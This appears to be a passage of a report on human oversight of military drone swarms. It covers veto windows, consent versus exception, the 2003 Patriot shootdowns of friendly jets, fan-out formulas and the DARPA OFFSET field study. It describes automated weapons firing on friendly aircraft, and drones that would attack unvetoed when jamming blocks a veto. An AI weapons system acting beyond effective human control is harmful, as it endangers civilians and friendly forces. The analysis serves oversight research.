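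The commander cannot keep up with a rush of 12 proposals a minute. Under management by exception, 24 percent would expire. Under management by consent, none would, but the queue would grow by about two proposals a minute until the rush ended. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, warn that the time vehicles spend waiting for their operator could lead to a system failure. An armed drone might run low on battery or lose sight of its target while it waits.

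### Consent and exception in experiments

The arithmetic assumes that people review equally well under both arrangements. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested this in 2002 with 12 participants, who controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft manually, by consent or by exception. The software's suggestions were always correct for some participants, while 5 percent were wrong for others.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews this experiment and a later one by the same group. Consent appeared to produce the best performance, the best situational awareness and the most trust with up to four aircraft. When the software was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of aircraft increased, although their trust improved when they took an active part in planning. Twelve people is a small sample, and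 target recognition in combat could easily be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

In other experiments in the review, operators who had to schedule and carry out tasks for several drones performed better under exception, while performance under consent could fall dramatically as workload increased. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if consent keeps people involved when there are few decisions but overwhelms them when there are many, as there often would be for a swarm commander.

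In work by Dunlap and colleagues, simulated combat drones proposed plans that the operator could accept, reject or replace. Here too, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and with more automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. The researchers had tested teams of four, six and eight drones and limited their final design to four.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants planned routes for one or three drones. Participants took longer when the automation did more of the work, because it was imperfect and they were checking its output. Adding automation could therefore lengthen the 6-second review.

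Ruff and Calhoun also found that people performed better when two related tasks had similar levels of automation. When the levels differed, the results suggested that people made mode errors, meaning they acted on a false belief about how the automation was set. A commander whose swarm used consent for some targets and exception for others would face the same risk. A mistake of this kind seems to have contributed to the death of an American pilot in 2003.

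### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents

Patriot, an American air-defense system, is the best-documented case of people supervising a weapon that can fire automatically. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator consents, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

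On March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

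A minute is twice the window in the truck example, and the crew had one track to judge instead of twenty. They mainly lacked information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio. They had no codes for one of the two identification systems that could have recognized the jet, and the Tornado's transponder for the other had apparently lost power without the pilots being alerted.

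The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

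It is less clear whether the Patriot that shot down the Tornado needed its crew's consent to fire or would fire unless they vetoed it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say Patriot operated by exception in both of the 2003 incidents, with about 15 seconds for a veto. According to the British summary, the crew had a minute to decide and then launched the missile, which sounds more like consent. If so, requiring approval would not have saved the jet, because the crew did approve.

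After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They had units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed.

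Central Command found that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). This may be the same order that Hawley describes, but Central Command attributes the launch to a mistaken decision to fire, whereas in Hawley's account the director never intended a launch.

Central Command also found that two batteries and the command center had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. Drones in a swarm could reinforce one another's errors in the same way. If two drones each misidentify 5 percent of trucks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same truck 0.25 percent of the time. If they run the same software and see the truck from the same side, the figure could be close to 5 percent, and a display reading "confirmed by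 two drones" would then give the operator little more evidence than one drone's identification.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, still judged the missile defense a substantial success. It noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so even a very low error rate could produce friendly fire. It thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and that operators needed more control.

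Patriot crews also needed better training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said some of the skills officers needed to track the airspace had declined because of a 12-year focus on ballistic missiles. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

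After the second incident, the Air Force required its own authorization for every Patriot shot, including in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorization, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Making the veto usable

A commander can review more proposals by approving them in batches. Suppose the 20 proposals include 12 radar vehicles, which the software shows as a grid of pictures with one approval button. If the commander spends 12 seconds on the grid, that leaves one second per picture instead of six. If each identification has a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the 12 is wrong. Batches are safest for types of target that don't look like anything civilian, and the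 commander should be able to remove a single picture without rejecting the rest.

A commander can also approve strikes by area and period instead of one at a time, such as any attack on missile launchers in one valley for the next ten minutes. This removes the time pressure, because the commander can study the valley before giving the order. But the commander approves targets without seeing them, as when releasing a phase of a CCAST mission plan, and a bus could enter the valley in the ninth minute. A cap on the number of attacks, for example four, would limit the damage if the software started making mistakes.

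If the default is to hold fire, the drones wait whenever the commander is busy or unsure. Waiting can mean missed targets, or casualties if the swarm is protecting people. The standby order for Patriot was a default of this kind, and it failed because one command both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. Separate controls for the two steps would avoid this, especially if the screen showed what each would do, such as "Three drones will attack immediately."

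A group-wide stop halts every attack at once, which is much faster than vetoing them one by one, but it has to reach every drone. If each of 40 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving a single broadcast, the chance that all of them receive it is only 13 percent. Sending it three times raises this to 99.5 percent if the losses are independent. The drones should also confirm that they have stopped, so that the commander knows which ones are still attacking. A group-wide stop also cancels correct attacks along with wrong ones, and an enemy who could forge it would be able to stop the swarm from attacking.

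People may also be slow to order a halt. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missing the other. People aboard made the decision to fire, rather than an automatic system. The launches came within about a minute of each other, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

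The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people on duty ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among its findings a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the crew didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough. One answer for a swarm is to let several people order a stop but allow only the commander to lift it. This would cause more false alarms, but the swarm would no longer depend on one overloaded person to notice that something is wrong.

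### When the link fails

The table shows what usually happens under each arrangement if the link fails, unless designers add a separate rule for lost links.

| Arrangement | What the drones do without a link |
|---|---|
| Consent for each strike | Attack only targets the commander has already approved |
| Exception | Carry out every attack they propose |
| Batch approval | Finish the approved batch and then hold fire |
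| Approved area and period | Keep attacking in the area until the time runs out |
| Hold-fire default | Hold fire until the link returns |
| Group-wide stop | Carry on, because the stop can't reach them |

Exception is the most dangerous of these because the drones take the lack of a veto as permission, and jamming can block a veto. A partial fix is to let a drone attack only if the commander's screen has confirmed that it displayed the proposal and the link has stayed up since. This proves that the commander could have objected, but not that anyone looked at the screen. It also means that the drones hold fire when the link is jammed.

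The Tornado case supports making a weapon's authority to fire depend on its communications links. The Patriot battery had less information than its neighbors but could still fire in self-defense. The British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the jet. Under such a rule, a drone that has lost contact might keep permission to attack a fixed radar that a person has already chosen, but lose permission to attack anything it finds by itself.

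### The case for exception

Militaries have a strong argument for an exception when they are under attack. If the twenty proposals are to shoot down twenty drones that will hit a base in 30 seconds, a commander who must approve each shot can stop only five of them. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that such a saturation attack could overwhelm people and make a high level of automation necessary. An incoming missile is also easier to tell from a civilian object than a truck on a road is. The American directive makes a similar distinction when it exempts some supervised defenses from senior review.

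The need for speed is a weaker argument for a short veto window when the swarm is attacking. A drone watching a parked vehicle can often circle for another minute, so the window may be short because of how the designers wrote the attack play, not because of the enemy. The designers could lengthen it by having the drone announce the target earlier or approach more slowly.

Militaries also want drones that can keep operating under jamming. But if nobody can send a veto, a system that attacks unless a person objects is no different from a fully autonomous one. A military that wants its drones to attack without a link should have to defend that choice directly, including the area, the time limit and the types of target, instead of counting a veto it expects to lose as human control.

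Critics of management by exception object that a person doesn't have control if the time to veto is too short to use. A person who can check only 5 of 20 proposals has no control over the other 15 at the moment of attack, though a decision made before launch may still limit those attacks. Hawley goes further and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation." On this view, more time helps only if the person also has the training and information to recognize a mistake.

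A reasonable compromise is to let the system engage incoming weapons unless a person vetoes it, and to require a person's consent for everything else. This is risky because the software decides whether an object is an incoming weapon. Patriot had classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as incoming missiles, so under this rule it could have fired on both jets without a person's consent.

Militaries can test whether a veto works by planting wrong targets among the proposals in an exercise, without telling the operators which ones are wrong. The proposals should arrive at the pace expected in combat. If the operators stop only 10 of 100 wrong targets, the commander should plan the mission as if 90% of wrong proposals would go ahead.

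## How many drones one person can handle

Besides checking targets, a swarm commander gives orders, deals with faults and keeps track of where the drones are. Published figures for how many drones one person can handle run from one to more than a hundred, mainly because they cover different kinds of work. US civil rules let a person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled up to 12 aircraft. The team behind CCAST, the swarm system from DARPA's OFFSET program, claims that one person can handle 100.

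### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can handle at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can work alone before its performance drops below the acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The formula is

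FO = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to spend 10 seconds on each of six others.

Seven of these drones need 70 seconds of attention in every 70-second cycle, which leaves their operator no spare time. Four would keep the operator busy 57 percent of the time, and five would take 71 percent. Performance can drop sharply above 70 percent, so four is a safer number than seven.

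Fan-out can also be high because the drones are slow. If a drone needs a new heading every time it reaches an obstacle, halving its speed doubles its neglect time to 120 seconds and raises the fan-out from seven to 13. But 13 drones at half speed cover slightly less ground than seven at full speed.

Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the results stop improving. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's search experiments reached a plateau at about eight robots, but it found no plateau for some other tasks.

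Performance can plateau even when the operator isn't overloaded. If there are only two targets to visit, a third drone adds nothing. Extra drones can also save little time because each one still has to fly to the search area. In one search simulated for *UAV-SwarmAgent*, the forecast time fell only from about 426 seconds with two drones to 393 with three.

### Drones that wait

The basic formula leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for its operator. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

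FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 10 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from seven to four. With 20 seconds, it falls to three.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out what to tell it, but the formula already includes that in interaction time.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defenses. Three people used each of four planning displays. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed caused 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. Reductions of that size would cut a fan-out of seven to between two and four aircraft.

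The smallest drop, 36 percent, came with the most automated display, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another display warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft in trouble. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

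Alerts can help an operator notice problems, but they can also pile up. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated search for disaster victims. When the image software was confident that it had found someone, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to check, because such software can mistake branches and rocks for people. An early version showed the drones' alerts in one tab and a software assistant's advice in another. Operators felt pressure to answer the drones and often missed important advice. The paper also cites earlier research in which experienced operators with demanding control tasks could work well with two drones but struggled with three.

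### Counting groups instead of drones

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that when robots work independently, the effort of commanding them grows in proportion to their number. A single command to a group spreads the interaction time across all its robots, so the formula counts groups instead of individual robots. If a play takes 10 seconds to call and keeps ten drones busy for 60 seconds, the fan-out is seven, and one person can handle seven groups, or 70 drones.

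However, some work still grows with every drone.

| Work | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Calling plays | More groups |
| Drawing a coverage map | More areas to mark |
| Picking drones by hand | More drones in each order |
| Freeing stuck drones | More drones, especially in a small space |
| Checking possible targets | More drones searching |

Suppose a commander has four groups of drones. Calling their plays takes 40 seconds out of every 70, or 57 percent of the commander's time, whether each group has 10 drones or 25. But if every drone also gets stuck once every half hour and takes 10 seconds to free, that takes another 22 percent of the commander's time with 40 drones and 56 percent with 100. With 100 drones, the two tasks together would take 113 percent of the commander's time.

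Group commands also require some supervision. In the sheepdog experiment by Yadav and colleagues, participants rated their workload at an average of 9.66 on a 21-point scale when they used commands such as "drive", compared with 11.87 when they steered by joystick. But they still had to watch the flock's shape and decide when to change commands.

### The Fort Campbell study

The best data on commanding a large physical swarm come from OFFSET's final field experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams and colleagues studied two commanders who had joined the CCAST team in 2017 and helped build the system. Both used the system's headset for 3 to 8 hours a week. A newly trained soldier would probably find the job harder.

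The team completed twenty shifts and collected data in twelve of them. Four of these took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, with only virtual vehicles. The other eight took place at the training town, mostly with a mix of physical and virtual vehicles.

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured room noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, speech and listening workload. It added a figure for visual workload and put the total on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

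Several parts of this estimate are weak:

- The visual figure came from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, because the commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset.
- The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.
- The microphone data were missing for some shifts, and the same model supplied an average instead.
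- Stress probably raised the physical estimates, since it affects heart rate and breathing.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in overload. At five seconds per estimate, that is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues print 3.19 percent, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the estimates "frequently" crossed the overload threshold. This is compatible with 3.1 percent if the crossings were many but short. Adams described them that way in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, saying that overload occurred "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time."

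Overload varied widely between shifts. Four shifts had none at all. On November 16, when DARPA's guests came to watch, 16.2 percent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes (70 of 432) were in overload. After the guests left, the figure fell to 4.7 percent.

The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on November 17. During a search, a commander can often lose a few minutes without serious harm. If the drones were proposing attacks, the same overload would last longer than eight of the 30-second veto windows in the truck example.

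### What caused the overload

The number of vehicles is a poor predictor of how often the commanders were overloaded. The table covers six of the twelve shifts. The vehicle counts come from briefings before or during each shift, so some vehicles may not have moved.

| Shift | Commander | Physical vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 11, 3:00 p.m. | A | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
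| November 14, 8:00 a.m. | A | Up to 93 | Up to 118 | 0.5% |
| November 16, 10:00 a.m. | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| November 17, noon | B | Up to 118 | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
| November 17, 2:00 p.m. | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| November 18, 10:00 a.m. | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |

Commander A had the study's highest rate of overload while commanding only 26 virtual vehicles, and almost none three days later with a much larger fleet. A simple limit on the number of vehicles can't explain the difference. Practice may have helped by the second shift, but the cause of the high rate in the first is unclear.

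Failed communications were a more important cause of overload. The longest overload came while the radio network was down. Commander B was trying to give orders to 30 virtual vehicles, and the system kept failing. About 20 minutes later, after more restarts, the same commander began a mission plan and then gave several separate orders, which brought the number of virtual vehicles with tasks above 100. The workload estimates rose but mostly stayed in the normal range.

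Later in that shift, the team launched physical drones in strong wind. Some of them fell, and the display wasn't showing any positions. Commander B's workload rose as teammates asked for the remaining drones of that model to return. The commander couldn't give that order until the position reports came back.

Blocked vehicles were another cause. The plan for November 16 was to launch every physical vehicle at once, which crowded the launch area. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to clear themselves, but with guests watching, Commander B started moving them earlier and so gave more orders. The highest estimate of the study, 70.23, came seven minutes into the shift, when the commander was trying to tell which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their task or mock enemies had disabled them.

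Some of that overload may have been stress. Fifteen minutes before the shift, Commander B rated their stress 7 out of 7. But the day's longest overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came after the guests had gone, while the commander was counting the drones that were active, disabled or in need of new batteries.

Commander A felt "red lined" when choosing vehicles by hand and when position reports arrived half a minute late. Both commanders also found it tiring to switch between the virtual town and conversations with teammates.

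Participants in the swarm experiment by Chen and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Their physical signs of stress stayed fairly steady while the robots completed tasks without help, but rose when a sequence of steps failed and the person had to go back to the language model.

The number of drones still matters indirectly, because a larger swarm crowds the launch area and puts more traffic on the network. When CCAST also started displaying the other OFFSET team's vehicles, the extra data slowed the headset's response. A larger swarm can therefore create more of the problems that overload its commander, even if giving orders takes no longer.

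### Did one person command 100 robots?

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title. Later work, including *GURU*, repeats the figure of 100, but the data support a narrower claim.

On November 16, one commander had 91 physical vehicles in the launch area, and 74 of them flew or drove in the first 35 minutes. The shift's total of 103 includes virtual vehicles that the team added after the guests left, and it counts every vehicle that moved at any point in two hours. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the number of vehicles moving at any one time may have been far lower.

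Larger physical fleets don't establish how many drones one person can handle. The team had planned to use 118 physical vehicles at noon on November 17, but the network failure kept nearly all of them on the ground. Later that day, the team launched a physical swarm of 81. On the afternoon of November 18, there were 140 vehicles in the launch area, but two people shared command.

Oregon State University's article describes up to 250 vehicles operating at once during the project. The largest fleet in the twelve shifts with workload data was 190 vehicles, 50 of them virtual, and that shift had two commanders.

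Virtual vehicles are a reasonable way to test how many orders a person can give, since the commander uses the same controls for them as for physical ones. But they are easier to supervise because they never get blocked, so commanding 91 physical vehicles is harder in some ways than commanding 125 virtual ones.

Fan-out also requires an acceptable level of performance. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but their results measure workload, not the share of targets the swarm found or missed. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether 90 vehicles accomplished more than 50 would have.

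The study is weakest on how much visual information a commander can handle. The targets were printed codes that software could read, so nobody had to decide whether a blurry figure was a fighter or a civilian. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network had little capacity and vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect even a few video feeds would add to the workload, and less reliable target recognition might too.

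The study also didn't measure visual workload, which Commander A considered the largest part of the job, at 35 percent. It used a fixed figure, which would not have changed even if extra drones had given the commanders more to look at.

The commanders' own ratings support the claim. Their workload ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with an average estimate of 47, so they didn't feel close to their limit most of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that an expert can direct about 90 physical vehicles through prepared plays, with a crew on the ground to change batteries and keep people safe. It doesn't show that the same person could judge what 90 cameras had detected.

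### When the swarm suddenly grows

A swarm's size can also change during a mission, for instance when reinforcements arrive or a network recovers. On November 17, Commander B's virtual fleet grew from 30 to 125 vehicles in one step.

Hunt and colleagues studied changes in swarm size in their experiment with colored drones that disappeared. Sixteen of the 34 participants saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 after each clip.

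Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy, but large increases lowered it and large decreases improved it. After a small increase, people reported a workload equal to or lower than usual for a swarm of that size, perhaps because the gradual change helped them adjust. The effects on workload disappeared when the size changed by eight drones or more.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh mentally, but the support for this is mixed. They state their hypothesis in two ways, and one version predicts that larger changes will move workload further from normal, the opposite of what they found. Participants did describe large increases as stressful, and one reported performing worse after them.

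The researchers sensibly recommend adding drones in small steps. A commander could launch reinforcements in groups of four instead of all at once. The researchers also suggest that a large change in swarm size might clear away leftover workload, but this makes sense only when the swarm shrinks, because a sudden increase lowered accuracy.

These results apply to watching drones for seven seconds, not to giving them orders. They are most relevant to the minutes after an outage, when a commander has to work out which drones have come back.

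### Five, ten and fifteen drones

A more realistic simulation suggests that people lose track of individual drones well before they become unable to keep a fleet working. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervise the inspection of five buildings. The pilots wore a headset that displayed a model of the site, much like the one in CCAST, and they could steer one drone by hand while the others flew automatically.

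Each pilot completed seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions. Some were about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next. Others were about the drones, such as how many had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within a minute. In the table, 1 is a perfect awareness score. The last column is the average number of inspection points per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

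| Drones | Awareness of drones | Awareness of mission | Workload, from 1 to 10 | Points inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 482 |

When pilots went from 5 drones to 15, they inspected more than twice as many points, and their grasp of the mission hardly changed. But their awareness of the drones fell sharply, with almost all of the drop between 5 and 10 drones. The inspection results alone would not have shown this decline.

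Drones in the largest fleet, of 15, inspected 32 points each on average, compared with 38 in a fleet of ten. Xu and colleagues connect this with the pilots' shift toward reacting to alerts. Another likely reason is that the drones were running out of points to inspect. The site had 532, so if each point counted once, 15 drones could average no more than about 35 each.

With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish buildings sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and tried to keep them safe. One pilot thought five would be comfortable in the real world but said, "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator."

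Using the fan-out formula, Xu and colleagues estimated that one pilot could handle at most 10.6 drones. They consider 5 to 10 more practical, because delays and faults in real flights would take up more of the pilot's time. The study had only six pilots, too few to set a precise limit, and the software may affect the limit as much as the pilots do. Two pilots asked for a way to group drones by building. Grouping would probably let each pilot direct more drones, but pilots would still need to find out why a particular drone had stopped.

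### Moving drones and judging targets

A commander can move a hundred drones with a few orders if the drones can handle most problems by themselves. Better routes, reliable radio links and automatic battery changes would let one commander move more. These improvements help much less when the commander has to judge targets. One play can send 50 drones into a village, but if each photographs a different vehicle, someone has to look at every picture.

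If each drone flags a possible target every five minutes, a swarm of 100 drones flags 20 a minute. If a person needs six seconds to check each one, those 20 take 120 seconds, so two people could keep up only by working without a pause. If each person should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the swarm needs three. Within that limit, one person could check seven possible targets a minute, enough for 35 drones, but would have no time left to command them.

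Software can reduce the number of checks an operator has to make. A search with *UAV-SwarmAgent* can leave the operator with dozens of pictures to inspect, so its designers propose ranking the pictures and merging those that show the same place. If ten drones photograph one truck, the operator would check it once. The designers haven't tested this with human operators.

Raising the software's confidence threshold also produces fewer pictures, but it makes the software discard more real targets. In a rescue, those could be people who need help. In an attack, a higher threshold protects some civilians from mistaken identification, though the software can still misidentify people with high confidence.

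A military that wants a person to judge every target should therefore limit the rate of attacks as well as the number of drones. In this example, the swarm could propose no more than seven targets a minute to each reviewer. Another hundred drones would let the swarm search more ground, but it would need more reviewers to attack any faster.

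## Sharing a swarm and handing it over

Once a swarm creates more work than one person can do, several people have to agree on who commands what. The table shows five ways to divide the work and the conflict each one can cause.

| Division | Example | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| By area | One commander takes the west side of a town, another the east | Drones and targets cross the boundary |
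| By vehicle | Each commander gets 20 of 40 drones | Both send drones to the same building |
| By function | One person moves the drones, another judges targets | One acts before the other has finished |
| By phase | One commander runs the search, another the attack | Knowledge gets lost at the change |
| Shared pool | Either commander can give orders to any drone | Both steer the same drone, or each assumes the other is watching it |

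Whether commanders divide a swarm by vehicle or by area affects who decides on an attack. Suppose a drone from the western half follows a truck across the boundary. If the swarm is divided by vehicle, the drone's own commander still decides. If it is divided by area, the decision passes to the eastern commander, who hasn't been watching the truck.

### Two commanders in one town

In the largest shift of OFFSET's final experiment, on the afternoon of November 18, 2021, the work was divided by area twice. DARPA gave the CCAST team the southern half of the training town and the other main team the rest. CCAST's two commanders then split their half at the command building. Commander A took the west, and Commander B took the east and also ran the mission plan and its signals.

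The CCAST team laid out 140 physical vehicles, 110 of them drones, and later added 50 virtual ones. The two commanders deployed 110 different vehicles, possibly including virtual ones. They worked in the same room and could talk, but neither could see the other's orders until they were issued.

The boundary became less useful toward the end, when both commanders were sending vehicles to the east side. B was trying to disable a fortified target that several vehicles had to approach at once. B ordered five drones to launch, but only one did. Meanwhile, A was sending ten drones to survey two buildings. The commanders avoided conflicts by talking to each other.

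Adams and colleagues asked both commanders afterward how sharing had affected their workload. Commander A said it had gone down, and trusted B to look after the east and speak up about anything near the boundary. Commander B said it had gone up, because there was more talk in the room, B had to warn A about possible conflicts, and it was sometimes unclear which of them had caused something near the boundary.

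Only A's workload was measured, and the evidence that it fell is mixed. The sensor-based estimate averaged 42 out of 100, about the same as the day before, when A commanded 31 vehicles alone. But some of the low readings came while A was waiting for B to launch the mission plan. A's own ratings during the shift averaged 37.5, the highest of A's seven shifts with data.

CCAST wasn't designed for two commanders. Its log left out orders from the mission plan and recorded the others without the name of the person who gave them, so the researchers couldn't work out who had ordered what. If the drones had been armed, an investigator would have had the same trouble working out who ordered a strike near the boundary.

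### The crew behind a single operator

The other OFFSET team, from the defense company Northrop Grumman, divided its work by function. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that one operator, working as part of a crew, controlled 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

| Role | What the person decided or did |
|---|---|
| Commander | Chose the course of action, started the mission, reacted to new information and could end the mission |
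| Operator | Turned the commander's decisions into plays, routes and no-go zones |
| Health engineer | Presumably monitored the condition of the vehicles |
| Field operations officer | Presumably directed the people on the ground |
| Eight or nine support staff | Placed the vehicles, switched them on and watched for safety |

An engineer from the radio supplier also helped, bringing the total to 13 or 14 people, or about 13 vehicles per person. "Single operator" is accurate in that only one person entered orders, but the swarm needed the whole team.

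The commander had software similar to the operator's but used it only to monitor the mission. To start one mission, the operator entered nine plays and drew 14 areas, routes and points. The operator also drew no-go zones around trees missing from the digital map, and so set some of the swarm's limits while carrying out the commander's plan.

With this division of labor, the commander can think about the mission without working through menus. But the operator has to translate the commander's words, as an orchestrator does, and might mark the wrong building. Reading the order back before sending it would catch some of these mistakes.

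### Shared pools in the laboratory

In theory, pooling reviewers shortens waiting times. With one reviewer, 8 target proposals a minute and 6-second reviews, the average wait was 24 seconds. If two such reviewers share a single queue that receives 16 proposals a minute, the wait falls to about 11 seconds, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog.

When the reviewers are this busy, a small delay can erase the gain. If checking who has which proposal adds one second to every review, the average wait rises to 47 seconds, nearly twice as long as with separate queues.

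In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared the two arrangements with 24 pairs of people. Each pair used 24 simulated robots to search for disaster victims. In half the pairs, each person had 12 robots, and in the other half, both people shared all 24. The number of victims found did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Pairs with a shared pool reported a lower workload than the other pairs, with a clear difference for the more heavily loaded partner. They also talked more, averaging 178 seconds per 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for the other pairs. Among the sharing pairs, those who talked more made fewer errors. The display marked any robot that someone was steering by hand, so the partner knew to leave it alone. If both tried to steer the same robot, they had to settle it by talking.

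People who share a pool of robots may divide it anyway. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien gave each of 30 pairs a pool of 24 simulated robots and let them organize themselves. Twelve pairs split the robots between them, 11 controlled all of them jointly, and seven did something in between. The joint pairs found more victims than the split pairs and marked their positions more accurately, but missed more victims who appeared on camera.

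That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of joint control, because eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the 12 split pairs. Half of the 30 pairs had such robots, which covered more ground. Their operators found more victims (15.9 on average, compared with 12.3) but also missed more. Joint control may still help somewhat, because the way pairs organized themselves also affected how many victims they found relative to the area they searched.

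Related experiments did not clearly favor either sharing robots or dividing them between operators. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) found that pairs of operators who each controlled 12 robots searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared 24, but found no more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) tested both arrangements with and without automatic route planning and called the effects of team organization "equivocal." *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) found that automatic planning improved performance but might weaken people's awareness of the situation.

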